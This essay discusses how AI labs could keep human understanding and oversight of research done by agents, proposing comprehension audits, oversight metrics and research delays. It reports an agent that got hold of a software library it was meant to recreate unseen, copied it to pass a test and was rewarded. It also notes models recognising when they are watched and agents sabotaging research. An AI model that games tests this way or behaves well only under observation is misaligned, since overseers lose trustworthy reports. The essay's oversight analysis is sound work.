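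Source code specifies exactly what the machine code has to do, because the rules of the language give each line a definite meaning. If the machine code does something else, the compiler is at fault and a programmer can prove it. An agent works from a request in ordinary language and decides whatever the request leaves open. For example, if a researcher asks it to compare two training methods, it has to decide how much to tune each one, and that choice can determine which method wins. A researcher who reads only the result may not know that the agent made a choice. A trained model is even less fully specified. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says that nobody can fully describe how such a system works as a whole.

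A compiler normally produces the same machine code from the same source and settings, so engineers can reproduce a fault and trace it, then change the source and rebuild the program. An agent may write two different programs in response to the same request. The lab can save the program it used, but nobody could rebuild that program from the request alone, so the agent's code is the only full description of what the program does. If people can't read that code, they have no simpler version to consult. Large training runs are usually too expensive to repeat, and Pachocki calls them experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI.

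Programmers all over the world test a popular compiler every day by using it, and one repair fixes the fault for all of them, but an agent's research code may have only one user. Another agent often checks that code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on code review, discusses the risk that developers will rely too much on such checks and that models will learn to get around them.

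Agents can also learn to pass a test without doing the task. OpenAI found that an agent required to recreate a software library without seeing the original had gained access to the original and copied it. The copy passed the test perfectly, and training rewarded the agent for it. This differs from a compiler bug, because compilers don't search for ways to pass a programmer's tests without doing the work.

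The comparison with compilers works best where people can check the result exactly. Anthropic's engineers could see whether the crashed jobs ran again without reading every step of Claude's search. Similarly, if Lean accepts a mathematical proof, nobody has to follow each line, though someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Few of the important decisions in AI research can be checked this way. No program can confirm that a team asked the right question or that a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

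Programmers also kept control partly because some specialists, including compiler writers, still read machine code and could help everyone else when something went wrong. A lab could depend on a few specialists in the same way, as long as they stayed in practice and could keep up with what the agents produced.

### The step that no case has tested

OpenAI's response is good evidence that people at a frontier lab can still stop automated research, even when stopping delays them relative to competitors. OpenAI shut down the container service on the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and five weeks later it had still not started its largest run.

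The evidence on noticing faults is mixed, since automated alerts worked but people twice misjudged what had caused them. Both OpenAI and the outside investigators depended on AI to read the records and explain what happened. There is no public case of people finding the cause of a fault this complex without AI.

OpenAI could repair its infrastructure by rebuilding it, but repairs to the agents' behaviour are harder to verify. Selsam argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so a retrained model might behave well in tests without having changed much. OpenAI is also using its own models to search its research systems for weaknesses. This is sensible because they may find faults that people would miss, but it makes the repair depend on agents as well.

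No public case has tested whether a lab can resume its research with less reliance on agents, or how much its staff could continue with the agents switched off. OpenAI restarted under tighter controls, but its researchers used agents more than before. Anthropic got its training jobs running by giving Claude the problem.

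## Proposals for testing and preserving human understanding

A lab can test how well its staff understand the work they have handed to agents before an emergency happens. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which the staff responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to independent auditors without AI help. If they can't, the lab would have to hold back anything that depends on the work until they can. Nobody has yet tried such an audit at a frontier lab.

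### How an audit would work

The auditors would spend months inside the lab, with access to its code, plans and experimental records, and would need to know the subject about as well as the lab's experts. They would audit one contribution at a time, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A contribution may include hundreds of agent runs, and the people who directed the work and accepted its results would be accountable for all of it. The auditors would choose some contributions because they are important or new, some because of warning signs such as a drop in review comments, and some at random.

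The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code and the records of past decisions, then list topics to ask about. At this stage they can drop an audit if the risk looks low or the records already show that people engaged closely with the work, unless they picked the audit at random. The team then gets short notice of a meeting. Its managers propose who should attend, and the auditors check the names against the history of the work and can require others to come.

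The meeting lasts about ninety minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Staff may use AI to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must disclose anything they learned only after they approved the work, because the audit tests what they understood at the time. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone present can answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

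The team needs a deep understanding of the contribution's design, how its code behaves and the decisions made along the way, and good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them. The auditors expect the team to understand the causes of a trained model's behavior only as well as the field as a whole does, which is often poorly.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases. In the first, a team has built a program that tries many training settings and automatically passes the best model to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code. The team lead describes the design well and says that the program excludes runs that stop early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague searches the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so a broken run could be selected as the best.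 Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

In the second case, an engineer repeats a test after getting an odd result and wrongly assumes that the second run settles the matter. The engineer can still describe what happened, which causes were plausible and what remains unresolved, so the team passes with some advice. This kind of audit tests understanding, not research taste, so a team could pass by clearly explaining an experiment that wasn't worth running.

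A team can pass, pass conditionally with a deadline for fixing lesser gaps, or fail. One critical gap is enough to fail. The lab must then pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. If a unit fails repeatedly, or fails on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal. The lab must not discipline individuals for a failure or count it in their performance reviews.

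### What a sample of audits can find

Auditors can examine only a fraction of a lab's work. If a team doesn't understand a share *p* of its contributions, and auditors examine *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the team doesn't understand 10 percent of its contributions. Twenty audits then have about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one contribution the team doesn't understand. If the share is 5 percent, the chance falls to about 64 percent, and raising it to 90 percent would take 45 audits.

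The formula holds only if auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognise it only half the time, a team's failure to understand 10 percent of its work is as hard to detect as a failure to understand 5 percent would be for perfect auditors. Twenty passes in a row would not prove much either, because a team that failed to understand 14 percent of its work would still have about a 5 percent chance of achieving them.

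Random audits work well for finding a widespread loss of understanding, the danger Bodkin and colleagues have in mind, but they are likely to miss a single dangerous gap. If only one of a lab's 500 contributions has such a gap, 20 random audits have a 4 percent chance of including it, so auditors also need to check the contributions where the risk is highest.

The proposed pilot would have 22 audits over three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit, not counting the auditors' training and setup. The pilot would not halt any work. It would test, among other things, whether two auditors grading separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. But if the auditors found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

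One way to check would be to question some people about work they had no part in, since they should do badly. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár et al., 2026) used this kind of comparison for research papers. Its software writes an exam about a paper, which the author takes under supervision, and scores the answers. In a study with 31 researchers, the scores predicted which papers were the participants' own with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen exam on someone's own paper would outscore a randomly chosen exam on someone else's about 90 percent of the time.

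That gives some support to the idea that understanding can be measured, and a largely automatic exam would need far fewer auditor hours. But a comprehension audit has to distinguish an engineer who worked through a design from one who approved an agent's version of it, which is harder than distinguishing an author from a stranger.

### The threshold behind the proposal

The theory comes largely from *Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which defines a "cognitive integrity threshold" as the least understanding that people in a given role need to oversee an AI system. They must be able to find errors in plausible-looking output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when the work should stop or go to someone else. Strength in one ability doesn't make up for the lack of another. Below the threshold, oversight becomes "empty", meaning that people still approve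 the work but could not correct it.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly. As long as the AI works well, it makes up for what its users no longer understand, so the results stay good and nobody notices the loss. Then something unusual happens, and people need all the missing understanding at once. In their view, more accurate AI doesn't solve this, because rarer failures give people fewer chances to practise.

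This is plausible, but they present no data showing a sudden collapse and suggest no number for the threshold. They answer the complaint that the idea is too abstract by saying that each field has to fill in the details. A lab could look for a threshold by testing many engineers' knowledge of one system, planting faults in it, and comparing each engineer's score with the share of faults they repaired. If success dropped sharply below some score, that score would be a threshold for that system. If success declined steadily, the lab could still set a pass mark, but it would only reflect how much risk the lab was willing to accept.

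Meeting the threshold also requires less than taking back control. Lin and colleagues don't require programmers to remember the syntax of a language, or doctors to diagnose patients without AI. A research team could therefore meet the threshold and still be unable to continue its work with the agents switched off.

### Metrics that stop short of understanding

Labs could also watch for a decline through routine measurements. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, several of which concern what they call the oversight gap:

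oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check while researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records than people do, a lab can monitor agents constantly, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking.

Chan and colleagues count understanding as part of oversight, but none of their metrics tests it directly.

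| Metric | What the lab records | How it could miss a loss of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often the lab catches an agent that it has told to sabotage research | Automated monitors may do all the catching |
| High-stakes decisions | How much AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and what oversight there was | Staff may accept advice they can't assess |
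| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including reviewing agents' work | People can read for hours without understanding |
| Defect retrospectives | Faults in agents' work, the type of review it had, and how long the faults took to find | Faults that nobody finds don't count |
| Subversion incidents | Agents' real attempts to undermine research | The count describes the agents, not the staff |
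| Headcount | Number and seniority of researchers | Senior staff may have stopped reading the code |
| Permission lists | What agents may do without human approval | People can approve work they don't understand |

The defect retrospectives would probably reveal the most. If human-reviewed code contained as many faults as similar unreviewed code, the reviewers were adding little. But a lab would learn this only after the faults were found, and Chan and colleagues rate this metric the hardest of the oversight measures for companies to set up.

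Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking for earlier signs in the records of staff working with agents, such as how precisely people specify a task, how often they question the agent and how long they spend inspecting its output. They would use these signs to decide what to audit, but acknowledge that steady figures don't prove anyone understands the work.

### Practice, records, apprentices and delays

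Audits and metrics can detect a loss of understanding but not prevent it. The most obvious preventive measure is regular work without AI, which some Anthropic engineers already do by choice, much as pilots practise flying by hand. Lin and colleagues propose making it a formal drill for anyone responsible for overseeing AI. If a drill showed that people depended completely on the AI, the institution would have to change how they worked, add a second reviewer or give the responsibility to someone else. Labs would probably gain more from practising diagnosis than routine coding, since pilots' thinking skills faded faster than their handling of the controls.

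Open projects such as Marin already keep written records of failed experiments. Agents could produce these records with very little human effort, and Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors treat missing documentation as evidence against a team. But *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that large amounts of explanatory material can lead people to give up on understanding a system and follow its advice blindly. Researchers may learn more from a few sentences they write themselves. Lin and colleagues suggest asking people to state their aims and assumptions before the AI gives its answer, although they expect people to fill in such prompts mechanically if their employer rewards only speed.

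Apprenticeship may be the best way to pass on knowledge that nobody can write down, but it requires junior staff. Toner and colleagues' workshop report suggests watching for labs that lay off entry-level engineers while hiring research scientists, as a sign that they expect to automate engineering soon. Such layoffs would also remove the jobs in which future senior researchers learn. Apprenticeship at the labs seems to consist mostly of ordinary work alongside experienced colleagues, and people now ask agents many of the questions they used to ask those colleagues.

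To address part of this problem, Bodkin and colleagues propose that when the expert on an important system leaves, the people building on that system should have about two months to show that they understand it. That may be enough time to learn a codebase, but the nuclear weapons designers thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026, suggests requiring American companies to do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Auditors inside the companies would check what the models were doing. The public would then usually get a model before its developer used it for research, and models able to sabotage research or shape their successors would have to wait longer for an opportunity to do so. No country has such a rule. According to Toner and colleagues,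 labs often use new models in their own research before releasing them.

A delay would give researchers time to learn a model's weaknesses before relying on it, but would not make them use that time. They could hand all their work to a nine-month-old model and understand that work no better than they do now. The proposal favors limits based on a direct assessment of risk over a delay, if regulators could make them work.

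### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to understand. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limitations. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify how much understanding is enough. It covers the system people oversee, not the research that produced it. An agent that writes training code for its own developer doesn't obviously count as high-risk, and Toner and colleagues point out that the Act may not apply to systems a company uses only internally outside the EU.

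Other industries test or certify people. American nuclear reactor operators need a licence, European drug manufacturers need a qualified person to take responsibility for their products, and executives of American public companies must certify their financial statements. Regulators can examine a reactor operator on well-established physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of how large models behave, so a comprehension audit includes few questions about the inside of a model.

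Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but its auditors check whether a company has the right processes, not whether its staff understand their work. American bank regulators have detailed guidance on the risks of statistical models, but the 2026 revision explicitly excludes generative AI and agents.

Both labs have promised outside evaluators employee-level access, which comprehension audits would need, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reports doubts about how independent such evaluators are. An auditor who depends on a lab for access or income has a reason not to fail its teams, so Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits by firms that the lab doesn't choose.

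### Lost speed and rehearsed answers

The pilot's 150 staff hours would hardly slow a lab down, but the halts might. A lab that stopped a major release because its engineers couldn't explain one component would lose time to rivals without such a rule. Many people at the labs seem to want limits that apply to everyone. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. But supporting a common rule is much easier than stopping alone, and the letter doesn't show that either company would halt a release on its own.

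The nine-month delay would be harder to sustain if only American companies had to follow it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and have trailed the frontier by roughly three to eight months, so foreign labs might soon be doing research with better models than American labs could use. AI Futures Project replies that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. That would help only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work, which nobody has measured.

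Staff might also have an agent coach them for audits. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder. In the fictional case, the team lead described the program well and failed only when the auditor asked to see the code. The auditors would also compare what people said with records from the time of the decision. Cramming has some value because a team that studies its agents' code before an audit learns more about it, but the team would still have approved the code without that knowledge.

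### When AI can explain its own work

If an agent can explain its work clearly whenever someone asks, people may not need to remember the explanation. This objection is serious because AI explanations do help people learn. Some of the best quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial came from engineers who asked the assistant questions about its code. Comprehension audits allow this kind of help, as long as staff learn from the agent before they approve the work.

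People may have to rely on an agent even when they have reason to doubt it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not be sure their AI was honest with them, yet needed so much of it that OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Lin and colleagues add that a reader who follows an explanation may be unable to reproduce the reasoning alone, and that explanations designed to persuade can make people check less. They recommend that the AI list its assumptions, the evidence it lacks and the ways it could be wrong, which at least gives people something specific to test.

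### Explaining and doing

If Polanyi was right that people know more than they can tell, some engineers who could rescue a failing training run will be unable to explain how, and may do badly in an oral audit. Others may describe a system fluently but not know what to do when it breaks. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for nerves and limited English, but their audit still consists of questions and answers.

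Labs could add practical tests. Lin and colleagues list one for software engineers, which is to diagnose a planted bug without AI. A lab could run the same test on a copy of its training system and time how long a team takes to find and repair the fault. Labs could also use logs of old training runs that went wrong to test engineers as well as agents.

Each exercise covers only some of the five steps of taking back control. People look harder for faults when they know they are in a drill, so a test of whether they notice a problem has to be unannounced. The red-teaming that Chan and colleagues propose could be such a test if the lab separately counted the sabotage that people caught without help from automated monitors. Testing whether a team could carry on with less reliance on agents would require a longer exercise, perhaps a week in which the team continued a small research project without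 agents.

Practical tests would also show whether the oral audits work. If teams that passed their audits were no better at repairing planted faults than teams that failed, the auditors were probably grading fluency rather than understanding. The largest training runs could not be tested this way, because no lab will sabotage one for practice. Engineers who can repair a small run may still misjudge a large one.
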